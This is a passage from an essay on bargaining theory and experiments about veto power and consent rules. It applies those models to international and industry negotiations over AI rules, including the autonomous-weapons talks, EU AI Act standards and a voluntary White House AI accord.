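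The groups departed from the theory when they started from more equal divisions. Nunnari's equilibrium predicts that groups will abandon, at the first opportunity, any division that gives both members without a veto a substantial share. When all three members had at least 15 tokens, the next division also gave each of them at least 15 tokens 80% of the time with δ = 0.75 and 55% of the time with δ = 0.5. When the two members without a veto shared most of the tokens, the next division was of the same kind 67% and 29% of the time, respectively.

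Other equilibria can explain part of this. With δ = 0.75, the parties can keep positive shares in a stationary equilibrium, but with δ = 0.5 they can't keep them permanently in any subgame perfect equilibrium. The 55% survival rate therefore suggests some inertia that the model doesn't capture, although tokens could also change hands within these broad categories. Generosity between the members without a veto doesn't seem to be the reason. When the veto holder proposed, they voted mostly according to their own gains, and in the less patient groups, a larger gain for the other made them less likely to vote yes.

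### When the other parties protect each other

Parties without a veto can have a selfish reason to defend each other's shares. Suppose that in Nunnari's equilibrium δ is 0.9, the veto holder has 0.2 and the other two parties have 0.4 each. If party 2 keeps its 0.4 forever, its total payoff is 4. If it helps take away party 3's share, it can get at most the whole unit for one round, after which the veto holder starts to buy party 3's vote, then party 2's, and so on. Party 2's total payoff is then at most about 3.27. If both parties expect the veto holder to gradually appropriate everything in this way, neither will help take the other's share.

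Protection fails if the parties are impatient. With δ = 0.5, keeping 0.4 forever is worth only 0.8, and party 2 would accept 0.63 now, which raises the veto holder's share from 0.2 to 0.37. Protection also fails if parties 2 and 3 hold too little. Suppose δ is again 0.9, but they have only 0.1 each, which is worth 1 to each of them over time. Party 2 can propose 0.34 for itself, nothing for party 3 and 0.66 for the veto holder. The veto holder accepts because it can soon recover the loss, and party 2's total payoff rises from 1 to about 1.11.

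Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, reach a similar conclusion for the same kind of three-party game. When the two parties without a veto are patient and start with high shares, they protect each other from expropriation, and the veto holder cannot get everything even in the long run. The equilibrium with this outcome is the only stationary one that treats the two non-veto parties alike, excludes weakly dominated votes and is coalition-proof. Coalition-proofness rules out equilibria in which a group of parties could gain by switching together to another plan that its members would then want to keep.

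Nunnari's continuity condition rules out the equilibria with lasting protection, while coalition-proofness selects one of them. Continuity is plausible if the parties react gradually to small changes. But members of a blocking coalition may treat any concession, however small, as the end of their arrangement, so a small change in the rule can have a large effect. Coalition-proofness suits parties who can talk privately and plan together, as negotiators usually can. Sethi and Verriest report that their results fit existing experimental data better than earlier models.

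Their model also implies that a veto holder can be worse off if it proposes too often. In an earlier version of the paper, Sethi and Verriest find that the veto holder can gradually take everything if its recognition probability is below a threshold, but that above the threshold there are also equilibria in which the other parties keep part of the unit by forming a permanent blocking coalition. When the veto holder makes most of the proposals, a party that has lost its share has fewer chances to win it back, so the others have more reason to stay together. A patient veto holder may therefore gain by giving up some of its right to propose. Sethi and Verriest compare this to a monarch who shares control of the agenda with the nobility and the bourgeoisie.

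## What people do in bargaining experiments with vetoes

Nunnari's groups kept fairly equal divisions for longer than his equilibrium allows. Groups also tend towards equal shares in simpler experiments, where the first agreement ends the game. Most of these follow Baron and Ferejohn's procedure, with a computer drawing the proposer. After a failed vote, the money shrinks or the game may end. The members are usually students who change groups after every game, so they cannot build a reputation.

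### Majority rule without vetoes

In 2003, Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer ran the first experiment on the version without a fixed last round. Their groups of five lost 20% of the money after each failed proposal. With three votes needed, the proposer in the stationary equilibrium pays two others 16% each and keeps 68%. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) reports that the groups agreed without delay and that proposers mostly paid only as many members as they needed. But proposers kept much less than predicted, even after many games. Later experiments under majority rule have mostly found the same.

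Voters follow the theory more closely than proposers do. Fréchette and Vespa (2017) varied the discount factor so that continuation values differed widely. About 90% of votes matched the prediction that a member votes yes whenever its offer is at least its continuation value.

### One veto holder

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, gave one member of a three-person group a veto and compared these groups with groups in which nobody had one. After a refusal, the money shrank by half in some games and by 5% in others. If all members are equally likely to propose, the stationary equilibrium predicts these shares for the proposer:

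| δ | Proposer with the veto | Proposer without it | Proposer when nobody has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.786 | 0.833 |
| 0.95 | 0.924 | 0.202 | 0.683 |

When players lose little by delaying, a proposer without a veto should offer the veto holder about 80% of the money, because the veto holder can expect almost as much by waiting.

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that veto holders who proposed kept significantly more than proposers without a veto, whether or not someone else in the group had one, but less than the theory predicts. The theory also predicts immediate agreement in every game, but groups with a veto holder took longer, especially when a refusal cost only 5%. Most of the extra delay came from proposers without a veto, who could not get their proposals through at once. In equilibrium, these proposers have to make the largest concession. In an additional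 treatment, Kagel and colleagues separated the veto from the right to propose and found that the veto mattered more.

Members without a veto accepted smaller shares when delay was costly. The stationary equilibrium above predicts the opposite. In it, a member without a veto accepts 14% when δ is 0.5 and only 8% when δ is 0.95, because patience strengthens the veto holder. The survey nevertheless calls the result consistent with the theory. The subjects may have reacted more to the money they would lose immediately than to their weak position in later rounds.

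### Unanimity against majority

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock argued that unanimity protects people from harmful decisions but makes agreement harder to reach, because anyone with a veto has a reason to hold out. Miller and Vanberg (2013) tested this at Oxford in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, where groups of three divided £20 that shrank by 10% after each failed round. They compared majority rule with unanimity, with 24 students under each. The stationary prediction is immediate agreement under both rules, on a split of 70:30:0 under majority rule and 40:30:30 under unanimity.

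Miller and Vanberg found that individuals rejected proposals more often under unanimity. This was not obvious in advance because, as they point out, a member might be more willing to vote yes when its refusal alone would defeat the proposal. Groups under unanimity also lost more money through delay, but they divided the money more equally and left nobody out.

*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) reports that 87% of proposals in this earlier experiment passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because unanimity requires more votes. If a majority proposal needs one responder's vote and that responder accepts 87% of the time, two such responders would both accept about 76% of the time. The remaining drop to 70% gives a rough idea of how much less willing individuals were to accept proposals under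 unanimity, though it ignores differences in the offers they received.

The loss from delay was small. If the passage rates stayed the same in later rounds, groups would lose about 1.5% of the money under majority rule and 4% under unanimity. In a follow-up experiment with δ = 0.5, the passage rates were similar, at 88% and 74%, but the same calculation gives losses of about 6% and 15%.

The follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2015), also compared groups of three and seven. Under majority rule, the larger groups more often failed to agree. Under unanimity, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that delay was equally common in both sizes. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model of binding demands, delay under unanimity gets worse as the group grows, but the subjects in the experiment had no way to bind themselves to a demand.

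### When a better fallback helps and when it hurts

Miller and colleagues extend the Baron–Ferejohn model to parties that may get different payoffs if talks collapse. After each rejected proposal, talks continue with probability δ. Otherwise they collapse, and each party receives its own disagreement payoff.

Suppose three parties divide one unit, δ is 2/3, and a breakdown gives party 3 a payoff of 0.5 and the others nothing. Under unanimity, each party expects its disagreement payoff plus an equal part of the gain from agreeing:

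yᵢ = rᵢ + (1 − Σrⱼ)/n,

where rᵢ is party i's disagreement payoff. Party 3 therefore expects 0.667 and the others 0.167 each. These payoffs do not depend on δ, so a good fallback helps even if breakdown is very unlikely. A lower δ only gives the proposer a larger advantage over the responders.

If two votes are enough, party 3 does worse than the others. Its continuation value is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for each of the others, so parties 1 and 2 propose to each other and leave it out. Party 3 gets something only when it proposes, and then it pays one partner 1/4 and keeps 3/4. Before the first draw, it expects

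(1/3) × (3/4) = 0.25,

while the others expect 0.375 each. Its continuation value is consistent with this, since it has a two-thirds chance of continuing with an expected 0.25 and a one-third chance of getting 0.5. Party 3 can expect only half of what a breakdown would give it, because it can't stop the other two from agreeing.

Miller and colleagues show that this holds more generally. Under any quota below unanimity, the party with the highest disagreement payoff never has the highest expected payoff in a stationary equilibrium with immediate agreement. Expected payoffs either fall as disagreement payoffs rise, or rise at first and then fall. Each party's expected payoff is the same in every such equilibrium. Under unanimity, the stationary equilibrium is unique whenever agreement is worth more in total than breakdown.

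Majority rule can even lead to agreements that destroy value. If a breakdown gives each of the three parties 0.4, they would get 1.2 in total by failing to agree, but only 1 by agreeing. Under unanimity, they never agree. With δ = 2/3 and two votes needed, a responder who refuses expects

(1/3) × 0.4 + (2/3) × (1/3) = 0.356.

It accepts 0.356, although a breakdown would give it 0.4, because refusing brings only a one-in-three chance of breakdown. If the talks continue, the other two may leave it out.

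### Testing the effect in the laboratory

Miller and colleagues tested these predictions with 240 economics and business students in Bilbao, half under each rule. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, and after each failed proposal the game had a one-in-three chance of ending. Each student played ten games with each of three sets of disagreement payoffs: 20, 20 and 20; 0, 20 and 40; and 0, 0 and 60. Agreement was always worth 40 tokens more to the group than breakdown. Each student earned €0.30 a token from one randomly chosen game.

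With equal disagreement payoffs, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. The results with unequal disagreement payoffs were as follows:

| Consent rule | Disagreement payoffs | Predicted payoffs | Average payoffs | First proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0, 20, 40 | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 30% |
| Unanimity | 0, 0, 60 | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 38% |
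| Majority | 0, 20, 40 | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 78% |
| Majority | 0, 0, 60 | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 79% |

Under unanimity, members with a better fallback earned more, as predicted, but most of this advantage came from the fallback itself. The member with a fallback of 60 tokens earned slightly less than 60 on average. Other proposers offered it only 51 tokens on average, and it sometimes voted for offers of 50 or even 40, although it could have secured 60 by rejecting every proposal until the game ended.

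Under majority rule, when the responders had different disagreement payoffs, proposers who offered a share to only one of them chose the one with the lower payoff 85% of the time, and 90% in the last ten games. The excluded member's loss was smaller than predicted and was statistically significant only when its disagreement payoff was 60. Proposers shared more equally with their partners than the theory predicts, and about a third of proposals gave something to everyone. The member with the highest disagreement payoff also recovered some of its loss when a game broke down.

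The consent rule affected delay much more than in the earlier experiments. In the unequal games, unanimity groups earned about 83 or 84 tokens in total, while majority groups earned about 95. A likely reason is that members could reasonably disagree about what was fair. With disagreement payoffs of 0, 20 and 40, an equal split would give each member a third, but equal gains over breakdown would give them 13, 33 and 53.

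### Refusals that cost the refuser money

The game with equal disagreement payoffs leaves less room for such disputes, yet more than half of the first proposals still failed under unanimity. The most common proposal, 40:30:30, was close to the predicted 42:29:29 but passed only 38% of the time. A split of 36:32:32 passed 57% of the time, and 34:33:33 passed 85%. Responders therefore often refused proposals over a gap of a few tokens.

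Refusing was usually a poor choice. Miller and colleagues calculate that, at the observed passage rate, a member could expect about 26.4 tokens after a refusal. If the other responder had accepted, a responder who turned down 30 tokens therefore lost about 3.6 on average.

Patient parties with vetoes can delay agreement in subgame perfect equilibria that depend on history, so delay alone does not rule out subgame perfect equilibrium. But Miller and colleagues found a pattern that even these equilibria cannot explain. When only one member refuses a proposal, accepting would have ended the game, and nobody could have punished that member. In any subgame perfect equilibrium, its expected payoff from refusing must therefore be at least as high as what it was offered. In the experiment, lone refusers lost slightly on average by refusing if their disagreement payoff was 20, and substantially if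 it was 0.

One possible explanation is that people make mistakes, but fewer when they would lose more by them. Under majority rule, a partner who refuses 40 tokens gives up almost 12 compared with what it can expect later. Under unanimity, even a proposer who offers equal shares can give each responder only about 6.6 tokens more than waiting would. A mistaken refusal therefore loses less under unanimity, so more proposals should fail.

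This explains the difference between the two rules in Bilbao, but not the difference between experiments. With δ = 0.9 in the Oxford experiment, members could expect about 28.8% of the original money after a refusal, so they stood to lose even less by refusing an equal split than members in Bilbao did. Yet 70% of unanimity proposals passed in Oxford, compared with 46% in Bilbao. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the Oxford data do not fit this explanation.

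### Letting the members talk

Talking matters a lot in experiments, and its effect depends on the consent rule. It should not matter in the stationary equilibrium, because every member can already work out everyone's continuation value.

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes two studies by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman. In the first, groups of five under majority rule could message any of the other members before the proposer chose a division. Delay almost disappeared, and proposers kept significantly more than they did without messages. The others competed to be included by telling the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least. Baranski and Kagel found the same in groups of three.

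The second study required unanimous consent. Communication again reduced delay, but proposers kept less and the divisions became more equal. Members had no reason to underbid each other, since the proposer needed all of them. Most messages were public and about fairness and equality, whereas under majority rule most were private and about prices.

The messages did not bind anyone, so they could change behaviour only by changing what members expected or what they cared about. Under unanimity, many divisions can be equilibria if the parties are patient and remember the past, and a public conversation gives them a way to settle on one. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but also with members caring more about fairness after discussing it.

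These benefits shrink when talking risks ending the game. According to the survey, in Merkel and Vanberg (2020) every second of communication raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could propose. Unanimity groups talked longer and broke down more often than majority groups, especially when their disagreement payoffs were unequal.

### Why equal splits attract people

A dislike of inequality does not explain why groups under majority rule often share equally among two members and leave the third with nothing. Miller and colleagues also cite a 2007 result by Montero that such a dislike cannot account for the more equal shares within these coalitions. Breitmoser and Tan (2017) suggest that people are more generous once their own payoff is above a reference point. They support this with the finding that people behaved differently in two games that should be equivalent for anyone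 who cares only about money.

Another explanation, from Agranov, Ali and colleagues' *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), is that people propose equal splits when the game is too complicated for them to tell who is in a weak position. In the experiment, 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 72 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) played games of one, two or three rounds in groups of three under majority rule. In the games compared below, a proposer who reasoned backwards could take at least 95% of the prize in the first round. Some Irvine students played other three-round games in which they knew less about who would propose next. In those games, the theory gives the first proposer between 54% and 92%.

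If the vote failed in the one-round game, the proposer and a second member each got 5% of the prize, and the third member got 90%. The proposer could therefore win the second member's vote by offering 5%. In the main three-round game, everyone got nothing if the last round failed, and the members learned who would propose next before they voted. The last proposer could take everything, so in the second round a member who was not going to propose last would accept a share of zero. By the same reasoning, the first proposer could take everything with the vote of a member who was not going to propose next.

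Agranov and colleagues counted a proposal as equal if the shares of those it included differed by at most 5% of the prize. The table shows how often experienced players made such proposals, and how much of the prize a proposer should have kept given how the others voted. The three-round figures are for games in which different players made the first and second proposals.

| Rounds | Equal proposals, Irvine | Equal proposals, Caltech | Best share to keep, Irvine | Best share to keep, Caltech |
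|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 15% | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 51% | 25% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 83% | 60% | 51% | 53% |

In the longest game, the way people voted therefore made proposing an equal split with one partner close to the best a selfish proposer could do. Inequality had no measurable effect on votes in the one-round game, but in the three-round game voters were much more likely to refuse unequal proposals. Irvine students in three-round games also voted the same way whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. If these students simply disliked inequality, inequality should have affected their votes in the one-round game too.

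A short calculation shows why a proposer who is unsure of the others might offer half. Suppose it thinks that a responder's threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and it expects d if its proposal fails. If it offers x to one partner, its expected payoff is

x(1 − x) + (1 − x)d,

which is highest when x = (1 − d)/2. A proposer that expects nothing after a refusal offers half, and one that expects 0.2 offers 0.4.

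Agranov and colleagues did not test unanimity, but the calculation extends to it. If two responders must both accept and their thresholds are independent, a proposer that expects nothing after a refusal maximises x²(1 − 2x), where x is the offer to each responder. The best offer is one third to each, so all three get equal shares. With n parties, the same reasoning gives everyone 1/n.

Unanimity is simpler in one respect, because the proposer does not have to work out which partner is weaker. Responders still have to judge what they would get by refusing, and if that is hard, they could use equality as a simple standard instead. That would fit the Bilbao results, where responders accepted 33 tokens far more readily than 30. But the model does not explain why responders still refused 30 after many games, when they had seen what usually followed a refusal.

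### What small experiments can say about the choice of equilibrium

The unanimity game in Bilbao has many subgame perfect equilibria. When every disagreement payoff is 20, the parties in effect divide a gain of 40 with δ = 2/3. This exceeds the threshold of one half for Shaked's construction with three parties, so any division that gives each party at least 20 tokens can be an equilibrium outcome.

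Subjects' proposals covered only a small part of this range, mostly between the stationary prediction and equal shares. This suggests that people do not choose freely among everything the theory allows, but when disagreement payoffs are equal, the prediction and equal shares are so close together that the experiment can barely distinguish them. They are further apart when the payoffs are unequal. When the member with a disagreement payoff of 60 proposed, the prediction was 82:9:9 and the most common proposal was 70:15:15. Most proposals under unanimity in the unequal games were nearer to the prediction than to equal shares, so bargaining strength still mattered.

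The members could see the proposals and votes from earlier rounds of the same game, so they could have rewarded refusals. But they met new partners in each game, so they couldn't build longer-term arrangements. Governments and companies that negotiate repeatedly can keep records and retaliate later. The experiments provide little evidence about whether such parties would develop the rewards and punishments that support unequal divisions.

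Small stakes also make costly refusals hard to interpret. A player who refuses 30 tokens when the expected alternative is 26.4 loses about €1.08 if the computer picks that game for payment. It picks only one game in thirty, so the expected loss is less than four cents. A negotiator with much more to lose might be more careful. But higher stakes do not always bring behaviour into line with the theory. Agranov and colleagues note that Güth and Tietz raised the stakes in two-person bargaining in 1988 and still strongly rejected the theory's predictions.

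## What the theory implies for negotiating common AI rules

The uniqueness results come from papers about legislatures, wage talks, treaties and abstract players, not AI. Applying them to AI negotiations is an inference from how those negotiations work, and people with inside knowledge of the talks might apply them differently.

Some work applies game theory to AI risks, but with simpler games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models play games in which two players each choose one of two actions. In one scenario, two rival states decide at the same time whether to limit autonomous weapons or to accelerate. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. This game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows why a common limit could be worth having and why a state might break it. It can't predict which limit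 the states would choose, because neither makes an offer.

The choice of bargaining model depends on whose consent a rule requires, what stays in force if a party refuses, whether some parties can go ahead without the others, and whether the parties can reopen a deal.

### Autonomous weapons: 128 vetoes

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. It has 128 parties, according to the United Nations' status page, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. For more than a decade, the parties have discussed a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

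All 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have to go along with any decision. This is at least partly a matter of custom. Before the second review conference, a CCW committee recommended a statement that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and never by vote. Any state can therefore stop the others from adopting a new rule under this treaty. It doesn't need this veto to stay free of the rule itself, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it.

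A refusal leaves existing humanitarian law in force. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), that law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, but it contains no specific limits on autonomous weapons. The parties can try again, since any of them may propose a new protocol at any time, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) also records a plan to consider holding a review conference every five years.

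States can also leave the forum and negotiate elsewhere. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* gives the example of supporters of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states voted at the United Nations in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

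A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) did the preparatory work. Its mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (quoted in CCW, 2025). The group worked from a draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), on the understanding that nothing in it has reached consensus until everything has. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026), the group's chair reports that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

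The seventh review conference followed on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, citing The Guardian, says that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, also wanted a treaty within a year, and that the United States proposed taking five years.

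In the early hours of 21 November the parties settled on two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the states will draft the text first and decide at the end whether all, part or none of it should bind them.

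### Why the weapons talks keep going

In the closest model, parties bargain under unanimity over how strict a single rule should be, and some are content with the status quo. If no alternative would make every party better off, the status quo is the only stationary outcome. If a mild alternative would do so, the agreed rule stays close to what the most reluctant party wants.

The talks fit this prediction fairly well. A reluctant state gives up almost nothing by accepting the November mandate, because the work must proceed by consensus, so every state keeps its veto until the end. RBC-Ukraine also reports that the United States and Russia had removed from an earlier draft a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The model predicts a weaker text when the parties that prefer the status quo have a veto.

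Two other explanations also fit the delay. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model of binding demands, immediate agreement among 128 parties is an equilibrium only if commitments hold at least 99.5% of the time. Most of the 128 probably haven't committed themselves to anything, so the real obstacle is smaller. The threats in Shaked's construction work among 128 veto holders at any discount factor above 0.008.

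Both of these explanations assume that there is a text that every party would prefer to the status quo. Better procedure could help only if such a text exists. The states' positions suggest that a binding limit would leave at least Russia worse off by its own reckoning, but a non-binding text may not. RBC-Ukraine says that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the talks but thought the American delegation was looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

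The procedure is also subject to a veto. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar dispute in 2024, when the parties could meet only informally. According to Reaching Critical Will, the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, and its president had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

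Bargaining models take the procedure as given, but parties negotiating common AI rules must first agree on one. A party that expects to do better under the present procedure will refuse to adopt one that gives a unique division, such as settling terms one at a time. The understanding that nothing in the rolling text is final until everything is agreed already rules out settling terms that way.

The 163 supporters could still write their own treaty, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. In majority-rule models, the threat of exclusion makes each party lower its demands. When the rules limit weapons, however, a state may prefer to be excluded, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario it does best when the other side limits its weapons and it keeps its own unrestricted. A separate treaty could still put pressure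 on the states outside it, for example by making the weapons disreputable. A state that expects this has a reason to block even a protocol it would never join. But if that pressure is weak, going ahead without the reluctant states makes refusal more attractive to them.

### Technical standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, states the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves most technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and the work went to their joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts, who draft the texts by consensus. Consensus here is weaker than unanimity and means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The national bodies then vote under a majority rule that takes population into account, and no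 country can block a standard alone.

The Commission's role resembles a veto. It checks a finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the law does not presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding duties. The Commission has less freedom than a true veto holder because it is supposed to judge the standard against its original request, not its own preferences.

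If the committee fails to agree, the duties in the Act still apply, but companies have to find another way to show that they comply. Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards arrive late or don't cover what they should. When a suitable standard appears later, the Commission repeals the specifications that the standard replaces. CEN and CENELEC review the standards at least every five years, so they can still be revised.

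Patient parties would settle on one predictable rule if strictness were the only issue and everyone preferred any standard to none, even with such an unusual list of winning coalitions. Neither assumption is safe. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity, and bargaining over several subjects can have more than one stationary equilibrium. Some companies may also prefer a vague duty to a precise standard, and they can press that view through the national bodies.

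Common specifications change the bargaining by replacing the status quo. In the five-party example, a change needs four votes, and any status quo between 0.1 and 0.7 survives. If the Commission set specifications at 0.6, the committee could not gather enough votes to replace them, even though a majority would like something laxer. If the national bodies failed to agree, they would in effect let the Commission choose. This gives those who want a lax standard a reason to compromise early, but only if they believe the Commission would act.

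CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline in the Commission's request. In October 2025, they decided on exceptional measures for the delayed texts. A small group of experts would finish the drafts, and the organisations could publish a standard after one successful vote instead of two. This leaves fewer points at which a draft can fail, but it also gives the drafting group more control over what the national bodies vote on.

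### Evidence from internet standards

Timothy Simcoe's 2012 article *Standard Setting Committees* is the closest empirical comparison. It uses a bargaining model like Merlo and Wilson's, in which parties may wait for the value of an agreement to change. Simcoe tested it on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteer working groups write many of the internet's technical standards. A group needs "rough consensus", which its chair judges without a formal vote.

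Standards took longer to finish between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a commercial business. To find out whether conflicts over money were responsible, Simcoe measured how many participants in each working group came from companies. He also compared official standards with documents that went through much the same process but had only informational or experimental status. A company has more reason to fight over an official standard, because it can favour the company's own technology.

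Greater commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the official standards, relative to the other documents. This comparison helps rule out causes that would slow down all the documents, such as more complicated technology or busier volunteers. The evidence is still observational, and companies may have joined groups whose work was already contentious.

As in these groups, experts from companies help to write the EU committee's texts, and those texts affect companies' costs. The committee's standards carry legal weight that IETF documents don't have, which gives companies more reason to fight over them. But if the committee fails, the Commission can write the rule itself, and the IETF has no outside body that can do this. Simcoe's result therefore suggests a cause of delay in the European committee, but not how long the delay will be.

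### Voluntary commitments among AI developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir also attended the meeting but did not sign, so the six could go ahead without them and nobody had a veto.

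Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, work with an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. A company that refuses keeps its own practices and remains subject to existing law. The companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and the text leaves open whether governments should later make these steps law.

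The companies have therefore agreed on the kinds of control they will have, but not yet on a common rule. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The reported terms also include no voting rule for the later meetings, so bargaining theory can't yet predict what standards those meetings will produce.

Bård Harstad's 2023 article *Pledge-and-review bargaining* studies agreements in which each party proposes only its own contribution, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement, and everyone must then approve the whole set. In Harstad's model, parties don't know exactly how long the others are willing to wait. If a party pledges too little, the others may reject the package, so each party takes some account of the others' payoffs, and gives them more weight the more uncertain it is. Harstad shows that each pledge maximises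 its own weighted Nash product. Because the weights differ from pledge to pledge, the result is generally inefficient.

A small example shows how much this weight matters. Suppose each of six identical companies chooses a level of safety effort x, which costs it x²/2 and gives each of the six a benefit of x. A company that considers only itself chooses x = 1, while x = 6 would be best for the group. If each pledge puts a weight of 0.2 on the payoff of each of the other five companies, x is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.

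The accord gives the companies even less reason to consider each other, because none of them can reject what another does. Each company then gives the others' interests zero weight and does only what it would have done alone. The signatories nearly say this themselves when they call the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies". A company that breaks its word faces no legal penalty, but the accord could still change behaviour if outside auditors or public attention put pressure on companies that do too little.

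A common testing method may become much more useful once every large developer uses it. If so, Evdokimov's condition for unique payoffs can fail, and an accord with a few members and one with everybody may both be equilibria. In the model, expectations could then decide who joins, and a public signing ceremony could influence those expectations.

### Matching the settings to the models

The table assumes, as most of the uniqueness results do, that behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds.

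| Setting | What a refusal leaves | Closest model | What the model determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons talks: all 128 parties must go along | Existing humanitarian law | One rule under unanimity, with some parties content with the status quo | The status quo stays if any party prefers it to every alternative | The legal form, and the terms of a rule with several parts |
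| EU standards: a weighted majority of national bodies, then the Commission | The duties in the AI Act, and possibly common specifications | One rule under a supermajority, with an outside check | One level of strictness for patient parties, if that is the only issue and any rule is better than none | Standards with several parts, and whether the Commission will step in |
| White House accord: each company decides for itself | The company's own practices and existing law | Pledges, and coalitions whose gain depends on who joins | Each company's own effort, if nobody can reject it | Who joins, and any common standard written later |

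The prediction in the first row is the firmest and the least hopeful. It holds even if parties remember past offers and refusals, as long as one party prefers the status quo to every alternative, because that party can refuse forever. The predictions in the other two rows depend more on whether parties are assumed to remember this history.

### Why lasting deals take longer

Patience also makes bargaining harder, as James Fearon pointed out in his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. States first bargain over the terms of a deal and then have to enforce it themselves, since no world government can. Political scientists had emphasised that patience helps states cooperate, because each fears losing the other's cooperation later. But if a deal will last, its terms matter for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

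Fearon models the bargaining stage as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. Suppose two parties must choose between two versions of a rule. Each gets a per year from its preferred version, b from the other version, and nothing until they agree. Let r be the rate at which they discount the future. In the equilibrium where both hold out, each gives way at a random time, at a rate λ per year. Waiting a little longer costs a party b a year, and it wins an extra (a − b)/r if the other side gives way in the meantime. A party is willing to wait or give way only if these balance:

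b = λ(a − b)/r, which gives λ = rb/(a − b).

Since either party may give way first, the expected wait is 1/(2λ), or (a − b)/(2rb).

| Discount rate per year | Payoff from own and other version | How long the rule lasts | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 and 0.40 | Forever | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 0.60 and 0.40 | Forever | 5 years |
| 5% | 0.55 and 0.45 | Forever | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 5 years, then no rule until a new deal | 1.1 years |

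Halving the discount rate doubles the wait for agreement. Making the two versions more alike shortens it, which fits Simcoe's finding that delays grow when companies have more at stake in the choice.

The parties wait because they can choose only between two versions. If they could divide the difference as finely as they liked, Rubinstein's argument would apply and they would agree at once. The war of attrition also has equilibria in which one party gives way immediately because everyone expects the other never to give way. The model doesn't determine which party gives way.

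The choice between a binding and a non-binding weapons rule has something of this form, since there are few positions in between. A binding rule benefits its supporters more and burdens its opponents more, so both sides have reason to hold out. The parties can leave that choice to the end and write a text in the meantime. But opponents then have to treat each clause as if it might become law, so a state that would accept a strict text as guidance may try to weaken it.

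The difference between the weapons talks and the White House accord also fits Fearon's argument. Six companies signed a one-page text that no court can enforce, while states have spent more than a decade negotiating a rule that might bind them. This is weak evidence, because the two cases also differ in the number of parties, the subject and the consent rule.

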